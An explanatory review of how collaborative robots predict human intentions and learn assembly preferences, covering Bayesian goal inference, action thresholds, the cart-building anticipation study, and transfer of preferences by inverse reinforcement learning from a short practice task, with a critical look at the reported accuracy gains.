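# Robots that predict human intentions and learn preferences to help in shared tasks

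## How a robot can help before it is asked

In robotics, proactive assistance is help that a robot starts without being asked, based on a prediction about the person it works with. Researchers study it in assembly, where a robot passes parts or tools to a worker; in homes, where it might set out items for breakfast; and in shared tasks such as carrying an object together or handing one over. A wrong prediction can leave an object in the wrong place or the robot's arm in the person's way. The robot therefore needs a way to work out what the person is likely to do or want, and a rule for how confident it must be before it moves.

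A worker at a bench is building small wheeled carts, and a robot fetches parts from a shelf. If the robot only responds to requests, the worker fixes an axle, says "wheel", and waits while the robot drives to the shelf and back. A robot that has watched several carts being built, and has seen a wheel follow the axle nearly every time, can leave for the shelf while the worker is still tightening the axle. The wheel is then on the bench when the worker's hands are free. But if the worker decides to mount the body first on the next cart, the wheel is in the way, the robot has to take it back, and the worker waits longer than if the robot had not guessed.

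The robot that waits for the word "wheel" is reactive, meaning that it acts only after a command or a completed human action. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024), a review of the field, starts with a similar choice for a welding robot. The robot can wait for a command, wait until the parts are in place, or work out which stage the assembly has reached and predict where the next part will go.

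### What the robot predicts and what it learns

A robot may predict a person's movement, such as where a hand will be in half a second, without knowing what the person wants. It may predict the next action, such as fitting a wheel. Or it may try to infer the person's goal, such as a finished cart. It cannot observe the goal directly. "Intention" can mean either the current goal or the planned next action, so it helps to check which one a given system predicts.

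Robots often use one of these predictions to make another. Hoffman and colleagues describe one system that infers a person's goal and then generates the movements that would lead to it, and another that classifies the person's movement (reaching, installing) and uses the result to guess the goal.

Workers with the same goal can have different preferences about how to reach it. When assembling a cart, for example, one worker may mount the heavy body early while another leaves it until last, and both ways work. It might be useful for a robot to learn these preferences because they may also hold for the next cart, and perhaps for a different product. A prediction about the next action is useful only until the worker acts.

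### States, actions and rewards

Many of these systems represent the task as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which parts the worker has joined, where the robot is and what it holds. Actions lead from one state to another, with some probability for each outcome. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the model includes a policy for both the person and the robot. The reward function scores each state by how much the person is assumed to value it. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates that function from the actions a person chose.

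The "Markov" assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so how the team got there does not matter. Since the robot cannot see the person's goal, researchers often use a version in which part of the state is hidden and the robot assigns probabilities to what that part might be.

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) use these ideas to define help. Completed goals have a value, which can depend on hidden things such as hunger. The person's actions have burdens, such as effort, and the person tries to get the most value with the least burden. They judge the robot by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The robot can help by saving the person a step, finishing something that would otherwise have stayed undone, or freeing time for another goal. A wrong action counts as extra work in the same comparison,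 because somebody has to undo or redo something. The comparison is much easier to make in simulation, because nobody can observe how a real person's day would have gone without the robot.

### Updating a belief

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the person's possible goals. When it observes an action, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in a goal = (old belief in that goal × likelihood of the action under that goal) ÷ (the sum of those products over all the goals)

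Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker is building either a cart with a body or a flat one, and the robot gives each a probability of 50%. The worker picks up the long screws. Someone building a cart with a body would do that at this point with probability 0.8, and someone building a flat cart with probability 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of a cart with a body rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. Another action with the same likelihoods would raise it to about 94%, while an equally strong hint toward a flat cart would instead return it to 50%.

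The robot's conclusion depends heavily on its starting belief. If most orders had been for flat carts and the robot had started with a 10% probability that the cart would have a body, the same screws would have raised that probability only to 31%. Hoffman and colleagues list this sensitivity as a weakness of Bayesian methods, along with their dependence on the designer's modelling choices. The rule also divides probability only among the goals on its list, so if the worker is making a wheelbarrow, the probabilities of the two kinds of cart will still add up to 100%.

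A designer can estimate the likelihoods by counting what people did in the past. A common alternative is to assume that people are "noisily optimal", meaning that they usually pick the option with the higher reward and make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. Neural networks can learn to map observations directly to probable goals without an explicit formula. However, they need a lot of data about people, which is hard to collect in specialised settings, and their outputs are hard to explain.

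### When a guess is worth acting on

An 80% belief does not settle whether the robot should set off for the shelf. That depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, B the benefit if it is, and C the cost of a mistake, both measured against waiting. Acting pays on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C).

As a second example, suppose a right guess saves 10 seconds and a wrong one loses 30. The threshold is then 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. At 80% confidence the robot should act, but the expected gain is only 2 seconds (8 from the right guesses minus 6 from the wrong ones). One trip in five delays the worker by 30 seconds, and the worker may well remember that trip better than the other four. At 50% confidence, acting loses 10 seconds on average.

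Horvitz made this argument before most of these robots existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* works it out for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. The four possible outcomes depend on whether the program acts and whether the user has that goal. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. When the expected utilities of acting and of not acting are plotted against the probability of the goal, the two lines cross at the threshold. In the formula above, B is the difference in utility between acting and not acting when the user has the goal, and C is the difference when the user does not.

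LookOut could also ask the user before acting. A question resolves the doubt but interrupts the user, so it suits guesses of middling probability. Horvitz also recommended limiting the harm from poor guesses. When LookOut could not find an exact date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A robot might likewise leave a box of wheels at the edge of the bench instead of putting a wheel where the worker's hands are. If that cut the time lost to a wrong guess from 30 seconds to 5, and a right guess still saved 10, the threshold for acting would fall from 75% to 33%.

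Patel and Chernova's household robot considers any action above an adjustable confidence level. They set that level at 10% because in their simulation it saved the most human actions while disturbing relatively few. The robot also checks the timing and its record of rejected placements before it moves, so the 10% level doesn't imply, as the formula would suggest, that a right guess helps nine times as much as a wrong one harms. A level chosen for moving household objects is also a poor guide to the right level for welding.

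### Anticipation in a simulated cart factory

*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) describes a robot in a simulated factory that chooses its actions by combining predictions with time estimates. A person brings parts to a shared workbench, and the robot fetches a welder, a rivet gun or one of two wrenches to join them. It predicts which tool will be needed next by counting how often each tool followed each arrangement of parts. It then compares the expected time of fetching a tool, returning the one it holds, swapping it for another, or waiting. These estimates include the time needed to correct a wrong guess.

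With a simulated partner who always brought the cart's body after its floor, the robot's best choice was to wait in the first four trials and to fetch the welder from the fifth onward. When the partner brought the body only 70% of the time, the robot waited in the first twelve trials. At one point in the assembly, it only put its rivet gun away and never fetched the next tool early, even after 31 identical trials. A mistake was very unlikely by then, but the wrench was on the far side of the bench and a wrong trip would have wasted too much time.

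How readily the robot acted before being asked depended on one setting, its estimate of how long the person's turn would last. With a long estimate, the robot treated waiting as wasteful and fetched the welder on the first trial. With a very short estimate, it became a reactive robot.

Hoffman and Breazeal then recruited 32 people from the MIT community to build ten carts each, with either this robot or a reactive one, and had usable task times for 27. People's best times for a single cart were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot, but their average times over ten carts and their times on the tenth cart were not, at the usual 95% level. The ratings favored the anticipatory robot much more clearly. On seven-point scales, people rated its contribution to fluency 5.7, against 4.1 for the reactive robot, and its apparent commitment to the team's success 5.0, against 2.8. Many people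 in the reactive group, who had heard nothing about anticipation, complained that the robot failed to predict what they would do. Trust was high in both groups and did not differ significantly.

Hoffman and Breazeal suspect that the average time improved so little because ten carts were too few. Several people noticed the robot's behaviour changing and tried different building orders to work out what it was doing, which distorted the counts it relied on. The screen also showed a best score that only a well-adapted team could reach, which tempted people to keep changing strategy. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run the longer experiment that would test it.

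### Idle time and fluency

Researchers use "fluency" to mean how smoothly a team's actions fit together. The common measures are human idle time (how long the person waits), robot idle time, concurrent activity (how long both are busy at once) and functional delay (the time between one partner finishing and the other starting). In the cart study, the person and the robot were in motion together 32% of the time with the anticipatory robot and 23% with the reactive one. The delay between the person putting down a part and the robot using its tool totaled about 10 seconds per cart with the anticipatory robot and 15 with the reactive one. Human idle time, the most obvious possible explanation for the ratings, did not differ significantly. Hoffman and Breazeal chose these measures after the fact to explain the ratings, so the results suggest possible causes but don't confirm them.

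In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such measures match how fluent a team looks. They showed online participants, about 50 for each measure, videos of a person working with a real robot, and varied the timing between videos. The timing made no difference to the answers to most questions. The clearest effect was that participants agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently when both partners were active together for 49% of the task instead of 28%. The time when both stood idle also fell in those videos, so either change could explain the result.

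Varying the person's idle time hardly changed the ratings. But idle time ranged from 73% to 86% of the task, so the person was mostly idle in every version. The raters were also watching a team, which is a different experience from working in one. Idle time is a good measure of waiting but a less reliable measure of how the cooperation feels.

A robot can also cause waiting when it chooses the right part but gets the timing wrong. *Probabilistic Human Action Prediction and Wait-sensitive Planning for Responsive Human-robot Collaboration* treats the start and end times of each step as uncertain and dependent on earlier steps. The robot updates its estimates of these times as it detects what the worker is doing, though the detections are also uncertain. Each length of wait has a penalty, and the robot picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

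### Three levels of proactivity

The robot's designers in the cart study knew that every participant was building a cart. Patel and Chernova sort robot assistance by how much the robot knows about what people are trying to do.

At their lowest level, L0, the robot knows both the goal and the human's policy, as on a production line with a fixed order of steps. They call this reactive assistance. The name is slightly misleading, because a robot that knows the order can bring the wheel early without guessing or waiting to be told.

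In collaborative proactive assistance (L1), the robot knows the goal but not the policy. For example, it knows that a worker is building a cart but has to infer from the worker's past behaviour whether they will want the wheels or the body next. Patel and Chernova think exact knowledge of the goal is realistic only in industrial settings with concrete, repetitive tasks.

L2 is unprompted proactive assistance, where the robot knows neither the person's goal, such as making breakfast, nor how they like to do it. Some systems infer the current goal from the person's first few actions and plan towards it, but by the time they have narrowed the possibilities to one goal, there may be little left to help with. Others learn the person's daily routine and predict future actions directly. These systems can get a mug out before the person reaches the kitchen, but they discard information about which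 actions belong together and what they are for.

### Why people are hard to predict

Seventeen years after the cart study, Hoffman and colleagues found that most systems still choose from a short list of goals, positions or strategies, or predict only a moment ahead. They blame the models as much as the data. Models that use the Markov assumption can't account for a memory that something in the room has just triggered. Reward functions usually treat people as rational, by a standard the designer chose, and leave out habit and impulse.

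Researchers also disagree on what an intention is. In one system it is a strategy for the whole task, and in another it is the object a hand is reaching for. A real worker may have a conditional plan, such as doing the other axle first if this wheel sticks, or a preference too weak to state. Some models from the 1990s were designed to represent conditional intentions and false beliefs explicitly. The probabilistic methods that replaced them use far better sensors but a much simpler idea of intention.

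The most important practical difficulty is that people adapt. A robot that acts on a prediction changes the situation it predicted, and the person responds to the robot, as the cart builders did when they started experimenting. This also makes methods hard to evaluate, because a fixed recording of human behaviour can't show how someone would react to a misplaced bowl. Patel and Chernova found that two methods that scored well on such recordings performed far worse once a simulated person could respond.

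## Learning a worker's preferences from a short practice assembly

A robot that knows what a worker is building still has to predict the order of the worker's steps. It could learn that order by watching the worker assemble the whole product several times, as Hoffman and Breazeal's robot did over ten carts. But demonstrating a full assembly is tedious if it takes hours. A workshop may also build a customised product, such as a satellite, only once, so a robot that had to watch the full assembly first would be too late to help.

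In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (2023), Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both problems. At the University of Southern California, they had each worker first do a practice assembly lasting a few minutes, called the canonical task. The robot estimates the worker's preferences from this practice and uses them to predict the worker's next action in the longer assembly, called the actual task. Patel and Chernova place the system at L1, the middle of their three levels.

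### Grouping earlier workers

In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021), the same group had first tried to learn from other people's demonstrations. Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues recruited 20 people to assemble an IKEA bookcase with 17 parts and 32 connections, and 18 finished it. The researchers asked participants to plan a sequence and work as fast as they could, but did not tell them what order to use. The number of possible orders has at least 24 digits, but 14 of the 18 made all the connections between long and short boards one after another.

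A robot could fetch parts, but only the worker could connect them. Connections that needed the same parts required the same help from the robot, so the researchers grouped consecutive ones into "events". A worker's high-level preference was the order of these events, and the low-level preference was the order in which the worker needed parts within an event. For example, some people attached every shelf to the boards on one side before starting on the other, while others attached both sides of each shelf before picking up the next.

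To find common preferences, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn one person's sequence into another's. An edit could add an element, delete one or shift one to a neighbouring place. Merging similar sequences produced three main groups for the order of events and two for how people attached the shelves.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to match a new worker to a group. The starting probability of each group is its share of the earlier workers, and the likelihood is the fraction of the group's members whose events match the new worker's so far. Their product is the share of all earlier workers who belong to the group and began in exactly the same way. The robot picks the most probable group, works out which event comes next, and repeats the calculation for the low-level groups to decide which part to fetch. If the worker does something no earlier worker did, every group gets a probability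 of zero and the robot can only guess.

The researchers tested this by leaving out one participant at a time, forming groups from the rest, and predicting which part the missing person would need next. Grouping people by their individual connections was 69.3% accurate. Using the order of events raised accuracy to 79.6%, and adding the low-level groups raised it to 82.0%. Both gains were statistically significant, but most of the improvement came from ignoring differences that were irrelevant to the robot. The errors came mainly from people who fitted none of the groups and from points where people with identical histories began to differ.

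The researchers also built a simple online version of the assembly. The 52 players who completed every round took about a sixth less time with assistance than with none, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the time saved came from good predictions. Pandemic restrictions prevented a full study with a robot. Two people built the bookcase with a robot arm, but they followed sequences the researchers had given them, and an experimenter entered each of their actions by hand.

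These groups are useful only for people building the same bookcase or something similar. If nobody has built a particular satellite before, there are no earlier workers to compare a new worker with.

### Features and weights

A practice assembly has different parts and actions from the real product, so the robot can't copy the worker's order from one to the other. The worker's reasons for choosing an order are more likely to carry over. In a preliminary study, some people left tiring actions until the end to avoid early fatigue, while others kept working on the same part to avoid switching.

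Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, turned reasons like these into six features that exist in both tasks:

| Feature | Value after each action |
|---|---|
| Same part | 1 if the action uses the same part as the previous one, otherwise 0 |
| Same tool | 1 if the action uses the same tool as the previous one, otherwise 0 |
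| Early physical effort | (1 − ψ) × physical effort of the action |
| Early mental effort | (1 − ψ) × mental effort of the action |
| Late physical effort | ψ × physical effort of the action |
| Late mental effort | ψ × mental effort of the action |

Here ψ is the share of the task the worker has completed, from 0 to 1. Using a share instead of a step number puts a short practice task and a long assembly on the same scale. The participants tried each action and rated how demanding it was, and the effort values came from these ratings. The researchers also had to add the worker's last two actions to the state, because a list of finished steps doesn't show which part the worker used last.

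The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s)

Each φ is the value of a feature, and each w is a weight that measures how much this worker cares about that feature. For example, a worker who saves heavy work for the end has a large weight on late physical effort. The score for a whole order is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and the robot assumes that the worker will choose the order with the highest score.

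The practice task has to give people a chance to reveal these weights. The version in the 2021 study had six actions. Four of them covered the combinations of physical and mental effort:

- screwing in a short bolt was easy in both respects
- screwing in a long bolt took more physical effort
- threading a wire through three small spacers took concentration
- threading a long wire through six spacers took both

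Some actions used the same part and two used the same screwdriver, so people could choose whether to stay with a part or tool or switch to another. On average, the practice task took 3.83 minutes and the actual task, a model airplane with 17 steps, took 8.81 minutes. This saves only about five minutes, so the argument for the method depends on products that take far longer to build.

### From one sequence to a set of weights

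Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from the worker's sequence, but many sets of weights fit the same sequence. For example, if every weight is zero, all orders are equally good, so whatever the worker did counts as optimal. Raising the weights on early and late physical effort by the same amount also has no effect on which order is best. The worker has to perform every action at some point, so early and late effort always add up to the same total over a full assembly.

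Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by giving every possible sequence a probability. Among all the probability distributions that match the observed features, they chose the one that adds no further preferences of its own. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

P(ξ | w) = e^(w·f(ξ)) ÷ Z(w)

where ξ is a sequence, f(ξ) is its feature values added up over all the steps, and w·f(ξ) is its total reward. Z(w) is the sum of the numerators for all possible sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sequences with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a sequence about 2.7 times as likely. This puts the "noisily optimal" assumption into a formula.

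The robot then looks for the weights that make the worker's sequence most probable. It starts with random weights and adjusts them using the gradient, which gives the direction of improvement for each weight:

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ξ | w) f(ξ)

L is the log probability of the demonstrations, f̃ is their average feature total, and the sum runs over all possible sequences. The gradient is the worker's average feature total minus the total that the current weights predict. If the worker stayed with the same part four times and the weights predict an average of 2.5, the robot raises the weight for "same part". It repeats this until the two totals match.

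Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for taxi routes. They used GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The predicted routes covered 79% of the distance that drivers took, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. Their model learned from well over a thousand trips, whereas a practice assembly provides one sequence of six actions.

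With so little evidence, the robot can learn a preference that the worker does not have. One person in the 2021 airplane study liked to leave physically hard actions until last. The last three actions in that person's practice sequence also happened to need more mental effort than the first three, so the method also learned a preference for leaving mentally hard actions until last. It then predicted the wrong first action for the airplane.

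### Predicting and correcting during the actual assembly

The 2021 method uses the practice weights unchanged throughout the actual task. The 2023 system uses them only as a starting estimate, because a worker may get tired, change their mind or care about something the practice task did not include.

At each step, the robot uses the current weights to work out the best way to finish the assembly from its present state, and predicts that the worker will take the first action in that plan. It re-estimates the weights only if the worker does something else.

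The robot can't tell much from a few early steps about how the worker will do the rest, so it updates its estimate using complete sequences. Each sequence starts with the worker's actions so far and continues with actions sampled from the robot's current policy. The robot treats these sequences as new demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. The observed actions pull the weights towards the worker's choices, while the sampled actions preserve some of the earlier estimate. To keep up with the worker, the robot stores one set of weights instead of a probability for every possible set.

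In an example with invented numbers, a worker has just fitted a bracket to the body of a cart. Three actions remain and can be done in any order: bolting down the body (effort 2), screwing a panel to the body (effort 1) and pressing a cap onto a wheel (effort 0). The robot uses two features. "Same part" counts the actions that use the same part as the previous action. "Late effort" multiplies the effort of each action by the number of these three actions already done, and adds up the results. The robot learned a weight of 0.5 for each feature from the practice task.

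| Order | Same part | Late effort | Reward with old weights | Reward with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, panel, cap | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.34 |
| Bolt, cap, panel | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.42 |
| Panel, bolt, cap | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.84 |
| Panel, cap, bolt | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.42 |
| Cap, bolt, panel | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.42 |
| Cap, panel, bolt | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.92 |

With the old weights, the best order starts with the cap, so the robot predicts the cap. The worker picks up the panel instead.

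The worker can now finish with the cap and then the bolts, for a total reward of 2.5, or with the bolts and then the cap, for 2.0. The maximum-entropy formula gives these continuations probabilities of 62% and 38%, and the robot samples them in those proportions. The resulting sequences contain an average of 1.38 same-part actions and 3.24 units of late effort. Across all six orders, the old weights predict averages of 1.20 and 3.72. Adjusting the weights until the averages match raises the weight for "same part" to 1.42 and leaves the weight for "late effort" at about 0.50. (To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores the steps before these three.)

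This changes the next prediction. The old weights would have scored the cap above bolting down the body again, by 2.5 to 2.0. The new weights score bolting down the body higher, by 3.84 to 3.42, because it lets the worker stay with the same part. However, they still give their highest score to the order that starts with the cap, which the worker has just rejected. The continuations were sampled using the old weights, which limited how far the estimate moved.

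The system predicted about 82% of the actions of 18 people building the airplane when it used both the transferred weights and these updates.

### Asking about a missing feature

Changing the weights may not be enough when the features don't include the worker's reason. In the 2021 study, the method predicted that one participant would screw on a propeller hub early because this step took a lot of mental effort. The participant left it until the end, apparently because the propellers might break during the remaining work, but none of the six features described fragility.

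When a prediction fails badly, the 2023 system shows the worker a list of candidate features on a screen. These are features the robot can measure but does not yet use, such as the space an action requires. The worker can choose a feature or decline to add one. The robot gives a chosen feature a random starting weight, then estimates all the weights again.

The robot asks the worker a question only when the worker does an action more than three steps before the robot expected it. In the cart example, the robot expected the panel only one step later, so it would adjust the weights without asking. This threshold avoids unnecessary questions and helps keep irrelevant features from making the predictions less accurate. In simulations with features that the worker did not care about, a robot that added a feature after every error predicted less accurately than one that used the threshold.

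Nemlekar and colleagues moved "same part" from the robot's starting features to the list of candidates. They then tested the questions in a follow-up study with ten people. One participant attached the propellers one after another, and the robot mispredicted the second action. When it asked, the participant chose "keeping the same part". Later the robot correctly predicted that the participant would keep working on the main wing.

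The threshold is a crude test, and the paper acknowledges that it is a simple heuristic. A large error could come from a missing feature, but also from a badly estimated weight or the worker changing their mind. The rule also can't trigger a question when four or fewer actions remain, because no action can then be more than three steps early. The worker can choose only from reasons that a designer thought of beforehand.

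### Assumptions about the worker

The method assumes that workers plan the whole assembly and choose the order that maximizes their total reward. Participants in the studies practised each action and planned their sequence before starting, which made this assumption more likely to hold. People who make up the order as they go may be much less consistent.

A later online assembly game with 22 players provides some evidence of this. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) used the game to test different practice tasks in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*. Many players chose poor sequences or changed their preferences between tasks, and even the best practice task led to only 42% accuracy. The game and the airplane differ in many ways, so inconsistency may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

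The method also assumes that the worker leads and the robot follows, so it ignores the robot's influence on the worker. For instance, the worker might use a part next only because the robot is already bringing it. The robot would then count its prediction as correct, even though it had influenced the worker's choice.

### Where the features come from

Someone has to decide beforehand which features might matter. An assembly that involves welding might need a feature for temperature and a practice task in which the temperature of the parts varies. The robot also needs a value for each feature, so participants in the airplane assembly had to rate the effort of every action.

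More recent methods reduce this work. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to change the features when a person corrects the robot in words. If someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on a laptop, the system can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that doesn't matter. The ability to widen features is important. An earlier method that could only add them scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow, on a scale from 0 (worst possible behavior) to 1 (best). The experiments involved navigation and moving objects on a table, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for preferences about assembly order.

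A low weight can also be misleading, since it may mean either that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they were concentrating on something else during the demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep the things they are attending to fairly constant. Their robot tells the person which of these features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same kind of detection to correct the robot's initial estimate and to direct people's attention when the robot asks about their preferences. Measuring variation takes at least two demonstrations, but the airplane studies collected only one practice sequence per person.

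The designer may not need to list features at all. *PECAN* (2024) trains a neural network on demonstrations of several tasks, and the network learns to represent the task separately from the style in which someone performs it. A person can then choose a style with a few clicks. However, the robot needs the demonstrations before it starts working with the person.

### Choosing the practice task

The researchers designed the original practice task by hand and refined it in pilot studies. USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023), which announced the system, listed automatic design as a next step. The 2024 study automates part of the design by generating many small tasks and scoring them without human demonstrations.

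One score, called information gain, measures how well a task separates people with different preferences. The computer samples many sets of weights, works out how a person with each set would do the task, and groups the sets that lead to the same feature totals. If Pᵢ is the share of weights in group i, the score is

H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

A task that everyone must do in the same order has one group and scores 0. A task that splits the weights into two equal groups scores 1, and the score rises with the number of equal groups.

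But the robot only needs to predict what the worker will do in the actual task, not know the weights exactly. The other score therefore measures how many of the weights that a practice task can't tell apart also lead to the same behavior in the actual task. In one simulation, a practice task with two actions gave better predictions than one with four. The longer task revealed more about people's preferences, but the differences it showed were less relevant to that assembly.

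For the model airplane, Nemlekar and colleagues scored 600 possible practice tasks, each with six actions, and had 19 people try a high-scoring one and a low-scoring one. The robot predicted 81% of their airplane actions after the high-scoring task and 75% after the low-scoring one. Both tasks let people work in any order and included easy and hard actions, but in the low-scoring task, all the actions that shared a tool also shared a part. When someone kept using the screwdriver on the same box, the robot could not tell whether they preferred to stay with the tool or the box. The high-scoring task included actions with the same tool and different parts, so people had to choose between keeping the same tool and keeping the same part.

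The researchers still had to specify the features and turn the selected tasks into physical assemblies by hand. They suggest that one practice task could work for several products if the same features matter in all of them, but they have not found a way to choose a task for products with different features.

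## How the transfer of preferences is tested

The robot in the airplane study predicted about 82% of people's actions, but that figure alone doesn't show that the practice task helped, because some actions were easy to predict. Few actions remain near the end of an assembly, and in the 2021 study a program that picked at random among the possible next actions was right 54% of the time.

To measure what transfer adds, researchers can run the same predictor twice, once starting from the weights learned in the practice task and once from random weights. They also have to run both versions with and without updating, because a robot that corrects itself after each mistake might do well from almost any start. The test should include people whose preferences change between the two tasks. For them, the practice weights could be worse than random ones, which researchers call negative transfer. Researchers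 also have to check whether better predictions help the person, since a robot can predict correctly and still save no time.

Nemlekar and colleagues made most of these comparisons in 2023. The scores in the table are the share of next actions predicted correctly. The 2021 row comes from their earlier study, which had no robot.

| What differed | Whose actions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Practice weights or random weights at the start, both updated | 20 simulated users, preferences unchanged | 0.73 and 0.69 |
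| Practice weights or random weights at the start, both updated | 20 simulated users, preferences opposite | no significant difference |
| Practice weights with or without updating | 20 simulated users, preferences opposite | 0.69 and 0.62 |
| Practice weights or random weights at the start, both updated | 18 people | 0.818 and 0.792 |
| Practice weights with or without updating | 18 people | 0.818 and 0.769 |
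| Practice weights or random weights, neither updated | 19 people (2021) | 0.866 and 0.828 |
| With or without the chance to add a missing feature | 10 people | 0.84 and 0.71 |

### When preferences change between tasks

In the simulation, the practice task had six actions and the product had ten. The researchers chose the 20 users' weights by hand, because weights drawn at random produced only a few distinct ways of working. When the users kept the same weights in both tasks, starting from the practice weights raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.73.

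This gain is modest, and the conditions were favorable. The simulated users had exactly the kind of reward function the robot assumed, and their preferences never changed, yet the robot mispredicted more than a quarter of their actions. Presumably several sets of weights fit the users' actions in the practice task, and some of these led to different behaviour in the larger assembly.

The researchers created users with "opposite" preferences by replacing each weight w with 1 − w for the second task. A user who cared a lot about a feature during practice (0.9) hardly cared about it afterwards (0.1). The practice weights then gave no significant advantage over random ones. A robot that kept the practice weights scored 0.62, and one that updated them scored 0.69.

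A misleading practice task did little lasting harm as long as the robot could correct itself. It is less clear whether the task did harm when the robot could not, because the 2023 study did not compare unchanged practice weights with unchanged random weights. The unchanged practice weights scored only 0.62, but random weights might have scored no better.

Real people are also unlikely to reverse their preferences completely. A more realistic case is the participant in the 2021 study whose practice sequence wrongly suggested a preference for leaving mentally hard actions until late. The participant's preference for leaving physically hard actions until last did carry over to the airplane, as did a habit of staying with the same part. The robot predicted 15 of the 17 steps correctly, and Nemlekar and colleagues attribute both errors to the false preference. An average score would not show that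 the transfer helped overall but did harm at two steps.

### How little the practice task added

With real people, the practice task raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.8%, or by less than half an action over the 17 steps of the airplane. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Updating raised accuracy more, by 4.9 percentage points, or a little under one action per airplane.

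The robot that started from random weights and updated them scored slightly higher (79.2%) than the one that used the practice weights without updating them (76.9%). The researchers don't report a statistical test of this difference. Still, if a designer could use only the practice task or only updating, these results give no reason to choose the practice task.

The 2021 study supports the same conclusion. In it, 19 students built the airplane without a robot, and the researchers checked afterwards what the practice weights would have predicted. Predictions were correct 86.6% of the time with the practice weights and 82.8% with random weights. Most of the improvement over picking actions at random therefore came from the model, and very little came from knowing the person's weights.

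Random weights probably did so well because the features already contain a lot of information. Any positive weight on "same part" favors predicting that someone who has just attached one propeller will attach another. The random version also had each person's own ratings of how demanding the airplane's actions were. It lacked only the importance the person gave to effort and to switching.

The practice task helped most at the start. Three actions were possible at the first step, so random choice was right a third of the time, while the practice weights predicted the first action correctly for 11 of the 19 people. This step accounts for more than a third of the total gain over random weights. This makes sense because a robot that updates its estimate has nothing to learn from until the person acts. The advantage might last longer in a long assembly with many open choices early in the task,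 but the nine-minute airplane assembly is too short to test this.

Another reason to be careful with these percentages is that the gap in scores between the two studies is much larger than the effect of transfer in either. Both studies used the same airplane and practice task, but the practice weights without updating scored 86.6% in 2021 and 76.9% in 2023. The participants were different, and in 2023 they had to fetch parts through a robot and hand back each tool unless the next action needed it.

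The comparison with random weights doesn't rule out that the robot learned only how people in general like to build things. A harder comparison would have used weights learned from a different participant's practice sequence, but neither study tried this. If those weights predicted how a participant assembled the airplane just as well as the participant's own, each worker wouldn't need to practise.

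### A missing feature matters more

The choice of features affected accuracy more than their weights did. In one simulation, the robot practiced without a feature that mattered to the users. Updating the weights of the remaining features gave an accuracy of 0.54, and adding the missing feature raised it to 0.66. After a large error, the simulation added the right feature without asking the user.

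The study with 18 people offered little chance to repeat this. Seven participants said they had considered how much space an action required, which was the feature the robot could add. Space affected the order of actions enough to trigger a question for only four of them.

The follow-up study with ten people was a better test. It left "same part" out of the robot's starting features and let people keep tools on the bench, so staying with a tool no longer forced them to switch parts. Both robots were proactive and updated their weights, but only one could ask about new features. That robot predicted 84% of actions, and the other predicted 71%. The difference is about two actions over a whole airplane, roughly five times the gain from practice weights in the main study.

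The comparison favors the questions, because the researchers removed a feature they expected people to care about and included it among the possible answers. Still, it suggests that designers should focus more on choosing the right features than on setting the initial weights, because a robot with the right features quickly corrects random weights, while one with the wrong features can keep adjusting its weights without finding any that fit.

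### Did the robot help?

In the robot trial, each of the 18 participants built the airplane twice, once with a proactive robot and once with a reactive one. The reactive robot's arm moved only after the participant had selected parts on a screen. The proactive robot moved to the predicted parts while the participant was still working and preselected them on the screen, so the participant only had to confirm. If the prediction was wrong, the participant selected the right parts, and the arm returned to its starting position before fetching them.

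People spent an average of 174 seconds waiting for the proactive robot and 184 for the reactive one. The difference was statistically very clear, but it amounts to only about half a second per step. The total assembly times, 588 and 593 seconds, did not differ significantly. Nemlekar and colleagues attribute this to the participants, who were not trained assembly workers and varied widely in speed. With so much variation, a saving of nine seconds in ten minutes would be hard to detect even if it were real.

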